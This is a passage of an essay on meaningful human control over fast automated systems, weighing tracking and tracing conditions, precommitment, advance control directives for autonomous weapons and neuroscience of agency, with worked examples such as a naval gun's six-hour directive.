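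Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. Tesla said in its defence that the driver had ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel. The car did respond to his proximal reasons, because it would have slowed if he had braked. But he also wanted to survive the trip, and the car didn't respond to that. It missed the lorry, and it also failed to detect that he was in no state to intervene, so it didn't slow down and stop in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes the car respond better to what people want. This is plausible for safety, which nearly everyone in traffic wants.

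It is harder to accept when people want different things. As an illustration, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give a car two rules:

1. respond to a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one;
2. among the reasons that the first rule allows, respond to the most proximal.

They then describe two drivers on a foggy night. Lucy is steering by hand and doesn't see a wreck in her lane. Her car swerves around it, because her plan to get home safely overrides her intention to drive straight on. John reaches the same wreck and sees that someone may need help, but wants to drive on. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because a legal duty to rescue is more distal than his wish to go home.

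Lucy's car serves her own purpose, while John's serves the legislature's. Both cars may be under human control, but John does not control his. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating cars like John's and that other rules could favour the driver. Still, the example shows that a system can satisfy the tracking condition while taking a decision away from its user.

The theory also leaves room for bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a weapon is under control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, because it responds to her reasons even though they are wrong. That makes it easy to blame her, but it fits awkwardly with the theory's condition about moral reasons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system must track normative reasons, the ones that count in favour of an action, rather than whatever motivates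 someone. Kozlovski replies with the example of a gambler who tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he means to bet his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, but it would be strange to say that the car was under human control if it refused to take him.

### When the reasons change

Sometimes the facts change while the reason for acting stays the same. When a lorry pulls out in front of a driver, she still wants to get home safely. A machine can respond far faster than she can, provided its sensors detect the lorry and its designers have made it brake for lorries. At other times people change their minds, or learn something the machine cannot sense. Suppose the risk manager hears by telephone that a client is about to go bankrupt and decides that the firm must stop buying for him. Until she enters the new instruction, the program keeps responding to a reason she no longer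 has. If that takes her ten minutes, a program that needs ten microseconds for each decision could make 60 million in that time.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider a similar delay in a vehicle on Mars, which receives commands about 14 minutes after someone on Earth sends them. They say the delay doesn't affect their scale because the order of the reasons stays the same. The order does stay the same, but a vehicle moving at five centimetres a second covers 42 metres in 14 minutes and may be in a crater before the command to steer away arrives. A standing instruction to stay out of craters would work better. A fast system can follow reasons that stay the same for longer than people need to revise them, and can respond to changes of fact that its designers have equipped it to detect. It would therefore spare the surrendering fighter only if someone had anticipated surrender.

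Kozlovski adds that reasons often don't settle what to do. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't exactly equal. He argues that the scale would need a unit for measuring reasons against each other, and that there may be no such unit. He overstates the problem a little, because the two rules need only a ranking. But a ranking by distance cannot help when the conflicting reasons are equally distant, as when a car can protect either its passenger or a cyclist. A person with time to think could make the choice and take responsibility for it, but in a fast system somebody has to make it in advance, or it will depend on a detail of the code that nobody thought about.

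### The thermostat that ignores a moral reason

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks that the tracking condition is too demanding. Wood (2026) gives the example of setting his office thermostat to 72°F (about 22°C). A colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition that could make him ill if the room is too cold. This is a moral reason to turn up the heating, and the thermostat cannot respond to it, yet the thermostat is plainly under Wood's control.

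A defender might say that this thermostat is too simple to count, so Wood makes it cleverer. It now uses sensors and machine learning to keep the room at what feels to him like 72 degrees. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room, which is bad for his colleague. Wood adds that he can change the setting only early in the morning. He still thinks he controls the thermostat and has simply been forgetful. Similarly, a man who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, though not where each bullet lands, and uses that control negligently.

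Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a partial reply, because their conditions apply to people and machines together. As long as Wood can walk over and raise the temperature, he and the thermostat can together respond to his colleague's needs. Even in the version with the morning deadline, he could have responded if he knew about the visit at breakfast. If he first hears of it at noon, he still controls the thermostat in the sense that it is carrying out his instruction, but it would be odd to say that he controls how cold the room is that afternoon. Similarly, someone can control the gun in this sense without controlling where its bullets go, which matters more to people nearby.

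Wood's examples therefore show that a person can control a device, and be to blame for what it does, when the device itself tracks no moral reasons. They don't show that the person controls every result. Defenders could also say that warmth for the owner is the only reason a thermostat has to track, just as a self-driving car need not follow the laws of war. That would save the condition, but it would also let them choose the relevant reasons to fit the verdict they want. Wood grants that the theory gives human control a solid philosophical grounding, but his own account relies on limits that people set before they release a system.

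### When nobody could have foreseen the result

The tracing condition has a different problem when a person could not reasonably have foreseen the later harm at the time of the earlier choice. The philosopher Manuel Vargas raised this problem about human beings in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). One of his examples is a manager who lays off employees rudely and is now too insensitive to see anything wrong with it. As a teenager, he deliberately made himself a jerk because jerks seemed to do well with girls. Tracing leads back to that decision, but a boy at school could hardly have foreseen how he would one day treat employees. If we still hold the manager responsible, his earlier choice doesn't seem to explain why.

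People who build learning systems can be in the boy's position. The programmers of Wiener's checkers programs could not foresee the tactics that beat them. If those tactics had hurt someone, it would be hard to blame the programmers just for starting the program.

Fischer and Neal Tognazzini answered Vargas in 2009 that a person need foresee only the general kind of result. The boy could have known that a jerk would treat people badly, even if he couldn't have known whom or how. Likewise, a drunk driver doesn't need to know which pedestrian she will hit. It is hard to say how general the description may be. If an engineer had to know only that software can go wrong, we could trace almost any accident to almost any engineer, but if she had to foresee the exact sequence of events, we could trace hardly any. A sensible middle course is to ask whether she could foresee the danger in enough detail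 to take a precaution against it. A trading firm can foresee that its program might send a flood of mistaken orders, and can install a limit without knowing when this will happen.

On this reading, Vargas's objection shows how often the tracing condition may fail, but doesn't refute it, because the condition already requires someone in a position to understand the system's possible effects. If nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred, then nobody had meaningful control over it, even if the designers kept careful records.

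### Turning the conditions into designs

The phrase "relevant moral reasons" is too abstract for engineers to design from, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that designers can work towards. The properties came out of discussions between engineers, philosophers and designers. The paper illustrates them with two scenarios, one involving a partly automated car and the other a program that scores job applicants' video interviews.

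The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers also to specify where and how a system ought to operate, and to keep it within those boundaries. Some boundaries are easy to enforce, as when software keeps a drone out of a forbidden area. Moral boundaries are harder to draw because people disagree about them, so the researchers want people, not software, to decide when a system should go beyond them.

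The people and the machine must also have compatible representations of the situation and of each other's limits. If the driver thinks the car is in charge while the car's software assigns control to her, nobody is steering. These representations have to include people's reasons and be updated as those reasons change, so the risk manager's program would need a quick way for her to enter what she has just learned. In hiring, employers, applicants and the program need to use a word such as "teamwork" in the same sense.

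Another property links what people answer for to what they can do. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

Ability includes having enough time to act. A driver may have full authority to take the wheel, but if the car warns her at the last second, she has hardly any ability to avoid a crash. It is therefore wrong to make her responsible for avoiding it.

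The remaining property is a set of explicit links between a system's actions and human decisions. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that she is responsible for it, and investigators should be able to trace any consequence back to the decisions that led to it. In practice, this means keeping records of choices about design and use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

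They regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient, and as matters of degree. They don't say how much of each is enough, and they argue for their proposals without reporting trials that show people control such systems better. The rule about ability is still definite enough to apply to fast systems. If a decision takes ten microseconds, no operator can correct it, so no employer should make an operator responsible for doing so. The responsibility has to lie with people who had time to act, such as those who designed the system, set its limits or decided to switch it on.

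## The view that control can be exercised in advance

People who design a system, set its limits or switch it on can control it afterwards only if their earlier choices still govern what it does. People make such choices about themselves when they expect to choose badly later. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He begs when he hears the song, but the crew keep rowing.

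Jon Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, uses the story to explain precommitment, which means deliberately restricting one's own later choices. In the book's first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), he says that people protect themselves in this way against passion, changes in their preferences, and inconsistency over time, as when someone plans to start saving next month and then doesn't. They remove an option, make it costly or slow to take, or keep themselves from knowing about it. The philosopher Bruno Verbeek gives a compact version of Elster's definition: a person commits herself if she acts now so that

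options she will have later ⊂ options she would otherwise have had.

The symbol means that every option she keeps was already among the others, and that at least one of the others has gone.

Fast machines present a somewhat different problem from the one Ulysses faced. He had time to choose at the mast but would have chosen wrongly, whereas a trading firm's risk manager might choose well if her program gave her time. The ropes also prevented Ulysses from acting, while someone who launches a weapon allows it to act and may give up the ability to recall it. Precommitment therefore explains why an earlier decision may deserve to prevail over a later wish, but it doesn't show that it is wise to give a machine irrevocable permission to act.

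Elster quotes Spinoza's remark that the crew obeyed Ulysses by refusing his later orders. In *Ulysses Unbound*, a magazine essay with the same title as Elster's book, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. The question may be harder for a machine's designers than for Homer's crew, who had clear instructions. If a new order arrives an hour after launch, the commander may have learned something important or panicked, or an enemy may be impersonating her. One sensible rule is to let later messages narrow what the system may do but never widen it, so that an enemy could disarm the weapon but not redirect it.

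A crew can also use its judgment. Elster's earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens*, required precommitment to work through some causal process in the outside world. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend is relying on the friend's judgment. If the drinker's child falls ill at midnight, the friend can reconsider, but a box with a time lock can't. An automated system is more like the box, because pleading won't change what it does, and neither will a good reason unless somebody has provided for that reason.

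### Devitt's advance control directive

Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in case they can no longer decide for themselves. Kate Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a military counterpart, the "advance control directive". A commander would sign it before an autonomous system began work that people could not follow or interrupt. Devitt argues that if an army thinks such a system is justified, it should set out the justification and the limits beforehand, though she doesn't claim that every such system is acceptable.

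She identifies three problems of responsibility. A commander may have to answer for many systems at once, such as a swarm of drones, or for systems that act too fast to follow, such as defences against cyberattack. A system may also be so slow that its supervisor's attention drifts, as when an uncrewed submarine spends weeks crossing an ocean and almost nothing happens.

Devitt proposes changing the speed of events in simulation. Testers would run a swarm through many scenarios at high speed and show the commander the range of results. They would speed up the submarine's voyage so she could see its choices at a human pace, and slow down the cyber defence so she could work through each decision. For example, if an air-defence engagement lasts 20 seconds, slowing it thirtyfold makes it last ten minutes. With lawyers and engineers beside her, the commander can pause it, ask what the sensors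 detected and how confident the software was, and change a rule she dislikes.

Deciding in advance gives a commander time to think about each case, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases. Suppose ten conditions matter, such as fog, jamming and nearby civilian aircraft, and each is either present or absent. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which at ten minutes each would take about 171 hours to review, more than four working weeks. The commander would have to review a sample, and whoever chose the sample would strongly influence what she approved. Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to be laborious and later ones to draw on a growing library of tests. That is reasonable, but Devitt reports no trial of the proposed method.

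The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also name who is responsible for each function, set safety procedures, and require records for later review. Devitt adds a condition from medicine, where a directive carries more weight if the patient understood her options and discussed them repeatedly with experts. If a commander's staff gave her only the facts that suited their plan, she has not made the decision freely, even if she signed the directive.

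Devitt also suggests thinking in terms of command instead of control. A commander answers for how soldiers carry out her orders without steering each one, and she might command a machine in the same way. The comparison helps explain why she can remain responsible at a distance, but Devitt notes that orders to people leave room for interpretation, while orders to machines must spell out many more possibilities. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. An autonomous system needs this kind of detailed plan, and the idea of command identifies who should answer for the plan without ensuring that it will suit the battle.

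In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) describe a trade-off in making decisions beforehand. People have more time for moral thought, but they know less about the circumstances than they might at the time of action, when there may be no time to think. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance, while keeping a way to adjust the plan at the last minute.

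They also had eight soldiers walk on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission with robots. Some valued control but didn't want to approve many of a robot's actions, which the researchers took as a reason to invest in advance instructions. But participants also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. Eight people's impressions of a simulation are weak evidence, but they suggest that good instructions may not be enough to make people feel in control.

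### Limits on place, time and target

Wood, who used a thermostat to argue that a device can be under control without tracking moral reasons, applies advance control to the most difficult case, a weapon that nobody can guide or recall after launch. He argues that people can control it by restricting what it can do. Some restrictions are physical. A drone with one grenade can't bring down a large building, and a drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Other restrictions limit where and when the weapon operates, or specify which sensor readings it needs before it attacks.

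Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell tanks from cars, but can't tell tanks from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when the farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still in the fields. She can also require a match from another sensor, or load a list of markings that identify things the weapon must never attack. Each limit rules out some of the things that could go wrong, and she can set it without knowing which tanks the weapon will find.

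Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. For Wood, control requires competent people in the policy loop who know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. He excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field, because their behaviour could depart from what people approved.

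Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do so. Wood says each hit carries out the soldier's will. If the weapon hits a bulldozer, and the soldier knew this might happen, he still controlled the weapon. Wood compares him to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are shooting, knowing that civilians may be inside.

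This is convincing when the soldier knew the risk and accepted it, but less so if the weapon destroys an armoured ambulance that nobody had considered. The ambulance is an armoured vehicle in D-14, so the attack fits the wording of the instruction, but the soldier wanted to destroy vehicles that could fight. He controlled where the weapon went and what kind of object it attacked, but not whether the attack served its purpose. If he should have foreseen the ambulance, he may be to blame for it. If he could not have, the difficulty that Vargas raised about tracing responsibility to an earlier choice applies.

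### When a machine extends a person's will

Wood calls a system "will-extending" if a person decides what she wants and uses the system to bring it about, and "will-offloading" if it leads her to hand over the decision. His main example of will-offloading is software that recommends targets, because its users may simply defer to it, as Schwarz also feared.

The distinction reverses the usual ranking of systems by how closely a person supervises them. A weapon that no one can stop may be under human control because someone thought carefully about its limits, while a program that only gives advice may weaken human control even though a person approves every strike. If the reports from Gaza are accurate, reviewers who spent 20 seconds on a target were close to Wood's case of the advisory program.

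But whether a system extends a person's will or lets her offload it depends as much on how she uses it as on the system itself. Wood accepts that, with better design and training, recommendation software can improve a person's judgment. A commander can also offload her will before launching an autonomous weapon, by accepting the manufacturer's default settings and a target description that another program produced. To find out whether the weapon extends her will, an investigator would have to ask how she chose its limits and whether she understood the alternatives. Devitt would ask much the same questions about a directive.

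Wood also accuses some campaigners of disguising a ban as a requirement for meaningful control. If meaningful control requires a person to direct each attack, no fully autonomous weapon can meet the standard. Many existing missile defences would also fail it, as would cyber defences that must respond before a person could. If each warhead counts as a separate attack, the standard might even exclude non-autonomous weapons that scatter several warheads.

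Wood is right that the strictest version has these consequences, but its supporters did little to disguise them. Asaro openly sought a ban, and Wood himself quotes Human Rights Watch as saying that only a ban can guarantee the control it wants. A standard also isn't wrong just because some weapons fail it, and Amoroso and Tamburrini showed that a strict rule can make an exception for missile defences. The two camps may be closer than the charge suggests. Wood quotes a 2024 article in which Heather Roff says that meaningful human control was never about direct physical control but about processes and rules that humans create and govern.

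Wood assumes good faith, meaning that governments and companies are at least trying to obey the law. He thinks any other assumption makes the inquiry pointless, because people acting in bad faith will ignore whatever rules we propose. This overlooks people who intend to comply but gain something by stretching a limit. An officer who needs results may extend a weapon's operating period from one hour to six and honestly believe the risk is still acceptable. For advance limits to count as control, someone other than that officer should be able to check how tight they are. Devitt describes an Australian system that includes legal review, testing, government approval before deployment, and a record that auditors can inspect. Such checks make good faith less important, though they can't replace it entirely.

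### Six hours beside a supply ship

An imaginary directive shows how far advance control reaches. Its model is Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can shoot down missiles by itself. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, navies use its autonomous mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where the targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. For this illustration, put a similar gun on an uncrewed vessel guarding a supply ship, and suppose that enemy jamming prevents anyone from contacting it. The commander has authorised it as follows:

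- **Area:** a square of open sea, 20 kilometres on each side.
- **Period:** 06:00 to 12:00.
- **Targets:** objects flying towards the ship at more than 200 metres a second and less than 100 metres above the water, unless they transmit a friendly identification code.
- **Shutdown:** the gun stops at noon, if its vessel leaves the square, if its radar or identification receiver fails, or after it has fired at eight objects.

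| Event | What the gun does | What the commander decided beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00: a missile approaches at 300 metres a second | Fires | To shoot down such missiles |
| 08:00: a rescue helicopter arrives at 70 metres a second | Holds fire | To spare slow aircraft |
| 09:00: an attack drone approaches at 50 metres a second | Holds fire, and the drone hits the ship | To leave slow drones alone, whether or not she thought about them |
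| 10:00: a friendly jet with a broken transmitter returns low at 220 metres a second | Fires | Nothing about damaged friendly aircraft |
| 11:00: a missile approaches while refugee boats are under the line of fire | Fires, and debris falls among the boats | Nothing about people on the water |
| 12:01: another missile approaches | Holds fire | To end the authority at noon |

The commander can fairly be held responsible for the system's response to the first missile, since she considered that kind of attack and authorised that response. Because of the same speed limit, the system does not fire at the helicopter but also fails to stop the drone. She is responsible for both results if she could have foreseen them because, as Devitt insists, a commander must answer for what a system fails to do as well as for what it does.

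The jet matches her description of a target even though she would never have approved shooting at it. She could have prevented the shot by routing friendly aircraft around the square, but only if somebody had thought of a broken transmitter. The boats are harder to plan for. She could set the gun to stop firing whenever its radar detects small boats below, but that would leave the supply ship's crew unprotected. To decide sensibly, she would want to know how many people were in the boats and how likely the debris was to hit them, and she can't know either at six in the morning.

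The commander can reduce the danger by shortening the period. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each hour that something important and unforeseen will enter the area, and that the hours are independent. Over six hours, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6 per cent. Over a day it is about 21 per cent, and over three days it is more than half. A time limit is therefore a real form of control, but with a shorter period she must renew the authority more often, which she can't do while her radio is jammed.

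### Whether the earlier decision should bind

Devitt admits that medical directives have a poor record. She cites a review by the physician Sean Morrison, who found abundant evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses develop in ways that patients didn't foresee. She replies that machines are not patients and that commanders can restrict them to a few predictable functions. But even when doctors can follow a directive exactly, it is debatable whether they should.

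In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who could no longer follow a book but seemed very happy. He supposed that, while competent, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness, and he argued that doctors should respect it. Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which concern what would make a person's life good as a whole. He held that only the earlier Margo could judge her critical interests, so her decision kept its authority after she could no longer understand it.

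Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medical ethics, disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). People who sign such directives may know little about what dementia will be like for them. Unlike someone who remains competent, Margo cannot learn more and change her mind. Many people also care less than Dworkin supposed about giving their lives an overall shape. In Dresser's view, Margo, who now enjoys her days, has an interest in staying alive that an earlier directive should not automatically override.

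Dworkin's argument supports advance control of machines less than it first seems to, because it concerns someone who has lost the ability to make the relevant judgment. The commander in the example still has that ability, but jamming prevents her from using it. If she learns about the boats at 10:30, her new judgment is better than the one she made at six, and Dworkin wouldn't tell doctors to ignore a competent patient who had changed her mind. The directive still governs the gun only because her message can't get through. That is a reason to give her a way to recall the gun whenever it is technically possible, even if her original decision was careful and lawful.

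Dresser's objection applies more easily to the commander's directive, because she writes it with limited knowledge and the interests of the people it affects may change. She can make the directive lapse when its assumptions fail, as it does when the gun's vessel drifts out of the square, but this only works for changes that sensors can detect. If the enemy crew launching the missiles surrenders by radio, a gun that only shoots at missiles can safely remain on. An autonomous weapon on its way to attack that crew would need to receive word of the surrender, and limiting where it operates or what it targets would not be a substitute.

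### Deciding for other people

A patient who refuses resuscitation accepts the consequences for herself, whereas a commander accepts consequences mostly for others, including the sailors under their command, the pilot of the jet and the refugees in the boats. Devitt replies that commanders also take risks, because they may face legal responsibility or suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. Those risks are serious and may make a commander more careful, but they do not mean that a refugee hit by debris consented to the danger.

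The story of Ulysses has a similar weakness when people apply it to whole societies. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* points out that Ulysses already had authority over his crew when he ordered them to tie him up. The story assumes this authority, so it can't explain where authority over other people comes from. A military commander has such authority over her crew, but not over nearby civilians. If she may expose them to danger at all, it is because the law of war permits incidental harm within limits.

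The rules that hospitals write for emergencies are therefore a closer medical comparison than a patient's own directive. Before an epidemic, officials may decide who will receive a ventilator if there are too few. They decide for strangers, most of whom will never be asked to consent. They can defend the rules by publishing them, explaining the reasons, and letting people object before the emergency begins. A commander can defend the general limits she observes in the same way, but she can hardly publish the hours and boundaries of a particular defence without helping the enemy evade it.

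## The view that agency does not need awareness of the moment

People are unaware of much of what happens when they act with their own bodies. A pianist, for example, doesn't choose each finger movement. If the playing is still her own action, agency does not require awareness of each step as it happens, and a machine's speed doesn't by itself end the agency of the people who use it. A commander who sets a gun's limits at six in the morning could then still exercise agency over a shot at seven, even if she doesn't learn of it until it is over.

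If agency does not need awareness of the moment, then people's inability to follow a machine's fast decisions is not a reason to deny that those decisions can belong to someone. Whether they do depends on how the person is connected to the fast process, and the human body is the best-studied case of such a connection.

### A flick of the wrist

The physiologist Benjamin Libet tried to measure when people become aware that they are about to move. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, recorded the readiness potential, a slow electrical change that scalp electrodes can pick up a second or more before an unprompted movement. Students watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, flicked the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it, and then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. The researchers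 had to average 40 movements at a time to get a readable signal, and only five students gave usable results.

In series where the students said they had not planned any movements, the readiness potential began on average 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active. By their reports, the urge to move came about 190 milliseconds before the muscle became active, roughly a third of a second after the readiness potential began. To check these reports, Libet and colleagues gave the students faint pulses on the hand at random times. On average, the students judged the pulses to come about 50 milliseconds earlier than they did, so the urge may have come only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which would widen the gap. Three students also said that a few of their movements had surprised them because they had noticed no urge.

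Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to act. They thought a person might still veto the movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before it, and that their experiment did not rule out conscious control of actions people deliberate about first.

*The performance of mind* (2026) points out that the students had consciously decided beforehand to flick the finger, and argues that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. On this reading, they were a little like someone who starts a program knowing what it will do but not when.

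### Noise and the decision to move

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, doubted that the readiness potential marks an early decision at all. In their model, activity in the brain's movement system drifts up and down, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. At each small step of time,

change in activity = (steady push − leak × current activity) × length of step + random noise.

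The instruction to move at some point pushes activity up, and the leak draws it back down. Together they hold it fairly close to the threshold until a random fluctuation carries it across.

The readiness potential then follows from the way researchers process their recordings. They line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. If someone averaged the price of a share over the hour before each time it rose to £10, the average would climb smoothly towards £10, although nobody had been preparing for that price. In the same way, average brain activity would climb towards the threshold even if nothing special had begun half a second earlier.

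Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also closely reproduced the early shape of the readiness potential, averaged over 14 people. They then interrupted participants with clicks at unpredictable moments and told them to press a button as soon as they heard one. If activity drifts all the time, the fastest responses should come when it is already near the threshold. The recordings matched this prediction. Before the fastest third of responses, the voltage had been drifting in the direction of a readiness potential for at least half a second before the click. This drift can't have been preparation for the click, because participants could not predict when it would come.

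Libet and colleagues considered a threshold model in 1983, but argued that something must still start the activity moving towards the threshold, and that this would happen when the readiness potential begins. In the 2012 model by Schurger and colleagues, this apparent beginning is largely a product of averaging. The brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report the urge. Schurger and colleagues leave open whether the urge itself helps to cause the movement.

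The question is not settled. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared actions people timed themselves with actions they made on instruction. Brain activity varied less from trial to trial as a self-timed action approached, which suggests some consistent preparation. The threshold model could reproduce this only with the added assumption that noise falls before the action. *Probing for intentions* (2025) found that the early readiness potential does not reflect people's awareness of preparing to move, and describes the signal's role in starting an action as contested.

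The view that agency does not need awareness of the moment does not depend on whether Libet or Schurger is right. On Libet's account, the brain begins the movement before the person knows about it, while on Schurger's, noise largely settles the exact moment. In both cases, the person had decided to make a movement of that kind and left the timing open.

Flicking a wrist is still a poor model of making an important decision. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) cites a proposal that four features together make an action voluntary: the agent is conscious of it, it is spontaneous, nothing external triggers it at the time, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. Most experiments examine only one of these features. Libet's students had no reason to move at any particular moment, whereas a person who blocks a payment or fires at a missile acts for a reason and in response to something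 that has just happened.

### Where a batsman looks

In cricket, the bowler usually bounces the ball once before it reaches the batsman. If the ball travels 18 metres at 40 metres a second, it arrives in 0.45 seconds. If it bounces four metres in front of him, he has a tenth of a second left after the bounce, which is less than half the time that Woods and colleagues' volunteers needed to press a button. He therefore has to begin most of the stroke before he has all the information he would like.

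In a study published in 2000, Michael Land and Peter McLeod recorded the eye movements of batsmen of different standards. The batsmen watched the ball's release, then moved their gaze ahead to where they expected it to bounce. After the bounce they followed it for 100 to 200 milliseconds. Good batsmen moved their gaze to the expected bounce sooner than poor ones. Land and McLeod showed that the time and place of the bounce could let a batsman predict precisely when and where the ball would reach him.

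In *The Head Tracks and Gaze Predicts*, Mann, Spratford and Abernethy later studied two of the world's best batsmen because nobody had examined the gaze of truly elite players. The researchers questioned the earlier claim that batsmen cannot watch the ball as they hit it. The two batsmen turned their heads with the ball and used their eyes to predict where it would meet the bat.

Both studies are about where batsmen look, which is only indirect evidence of what they are aware of. But they show that skill at this speed consists largely of preparing and predicting, and that very little of it can be deliberation at the moment of contact. Even so, people still consider the stroke the batsman's own action.

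### Three levels of intention

In *The phenomenology of action*, the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie (2008) explains how an action can belong to someone who does not consciously control its details. She distinguishes three levels of intention. A distal intention settles what to do and why, perhaps years ahead. A proximal intention fits the plan to the situation the person now sees and includes the decision to start. A motor intention sets the precise movements and corrects them as they unfold.

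A batsman might form a distal intention before an innings to score quickly. When he sees a ball he can attack, he forms a proximal intention to hit it. His motor system then sets the angle and speed of the bat in a way he could not put into words. Proximal intentions work at the speed of conscious perception and thought, and the motor system works faster. Pacherie accepts that a person may have very little conscious control during an extremely fast action.

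The levels work together. A distal intention continues to guide the action as a whole after it has begun, so a person can revise her plan or give up if she notices a side effect that conflicts with her reasons for acting. Some actions skip the higher levels at first, as when someone starts a routine task without thinking, then notices what she is doing and decides to carry on.

Pacherie supports the separation of levels with experiments in which people pointed at a target that jumped as they began to move. They corrected their aim accurately without noticing that the target had moved or that they had adjusted. In a version by Pisella, Arzi and Rossetti, participants had to follow the target if it jumped but stop if it changed colour. When it did both, their hands still went to the new position within a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds.

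This last result suggests that a fast process can be part of a person's agency even when it briefly departs from what she intends, since we don't usually say that people lose agency whenever they point. But it also gives a reason to doubt this, because the hand keeps carrying out an intention that the person has already dropped, as the risk manager's program did until she entered her new instruction.

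In *Intentions*, Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) discuss a closer parallel to programming, the if-then plan. A person resolves that when she gets home from work, she will put on her running shoes, rather than resolving only to exercise more. Good evidence shows that such plans help people do what they intend, apparently because the cue sets off the action automatically. The plan can fail if the cue never comes, or if it comes when something unexpected makes the action a bad idea, much as the naval gun's rules allowed it to fire above the refugee boats.

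Mylopoulos and Pacherie also use an old puzzle to show that an intention has to cause its result in the right way. John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but when he sees his beloved he is so overcome that his legs give way and he sinks to his knees. His intention helped cause the movement he wanted, yet he did not kneel. On their account, the motor intention that should have guided the movement is missing.

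The same test applies to a machine. Suppose a trader writes a program to sell her firm's shares in a bank. While installing it, she accidentally crashes a server, which triggers an emergency sale of everything the firm owns, including the bank shares. Her intention led to their sale, but she didn't sell them in the way that matters for agency. If the program had worked, adjusting its orders to the market to meet the goal she set, it would have carried out her decision roughly as the motor system carries out the batsman's.

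### Thinking spread across people and machines

Pacherie's model describes what happens within one person. N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who writes about technology, extends a similar idea to arrangements of people and machines. In *Unthought* (2017), she argues that cognition is much wider than consciousness and includes any process that interprets information in a context that gives it meaning. People do much of this without awareness, as when they recognise a face or keep their balance. Many technical systems also count, because they take in information and select among possible responses.

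Hayles uses the term "cognitive assemblage" for people and technical systems connected so that information and decisions pass between them. Automated trading is one of her main cases. People write and withdraw the programs and choose their strategies. She describes human agency here as "punctuated", because people do a lot during long periods of preparation and then nothing while the system runs. On this account, a trader doesn't lose her agency just because she plays no part in a particular trade. It lies at the points where she can alter how the programs work.

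Media theorist Mark Hansen sees a larger break with the past. Photographs and films recorded the world for people to look at, but in *Feed-Forward* (2015) Hansen argues that sensors and networks now gather data and act on it too fast for people to be conscious of it. People learn about these processes only afterwards, through data they can then use to influence what happens next. Hansen calls this "feed-forward".

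For example, a wristband might record a change in its wearer's pulse that she never felt and show it to her that evening. By then she cannot respond to the change, but she has learned something about her body that she could not have sensed, and she can change what she does tomorrow. Hansen therefore sees a gain as well as a loss. He also worries that the companies that collect such data can use it to influence people before they are aware of anything.

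Hayles and Hansen interpret technology in ways that an experiment could not easily confirm or refute. They argue persuasively that a person's part in a fast process may come before and after it, but they are less helpful on who is in charge. Calling a trading firm, its programs and its rivals one assemblage shows how information flows between them, but a junior analyst and the head of trading belong to the same assemblage, and perhaps only one of them can stop the trading.

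### Whether a market is like a batsman

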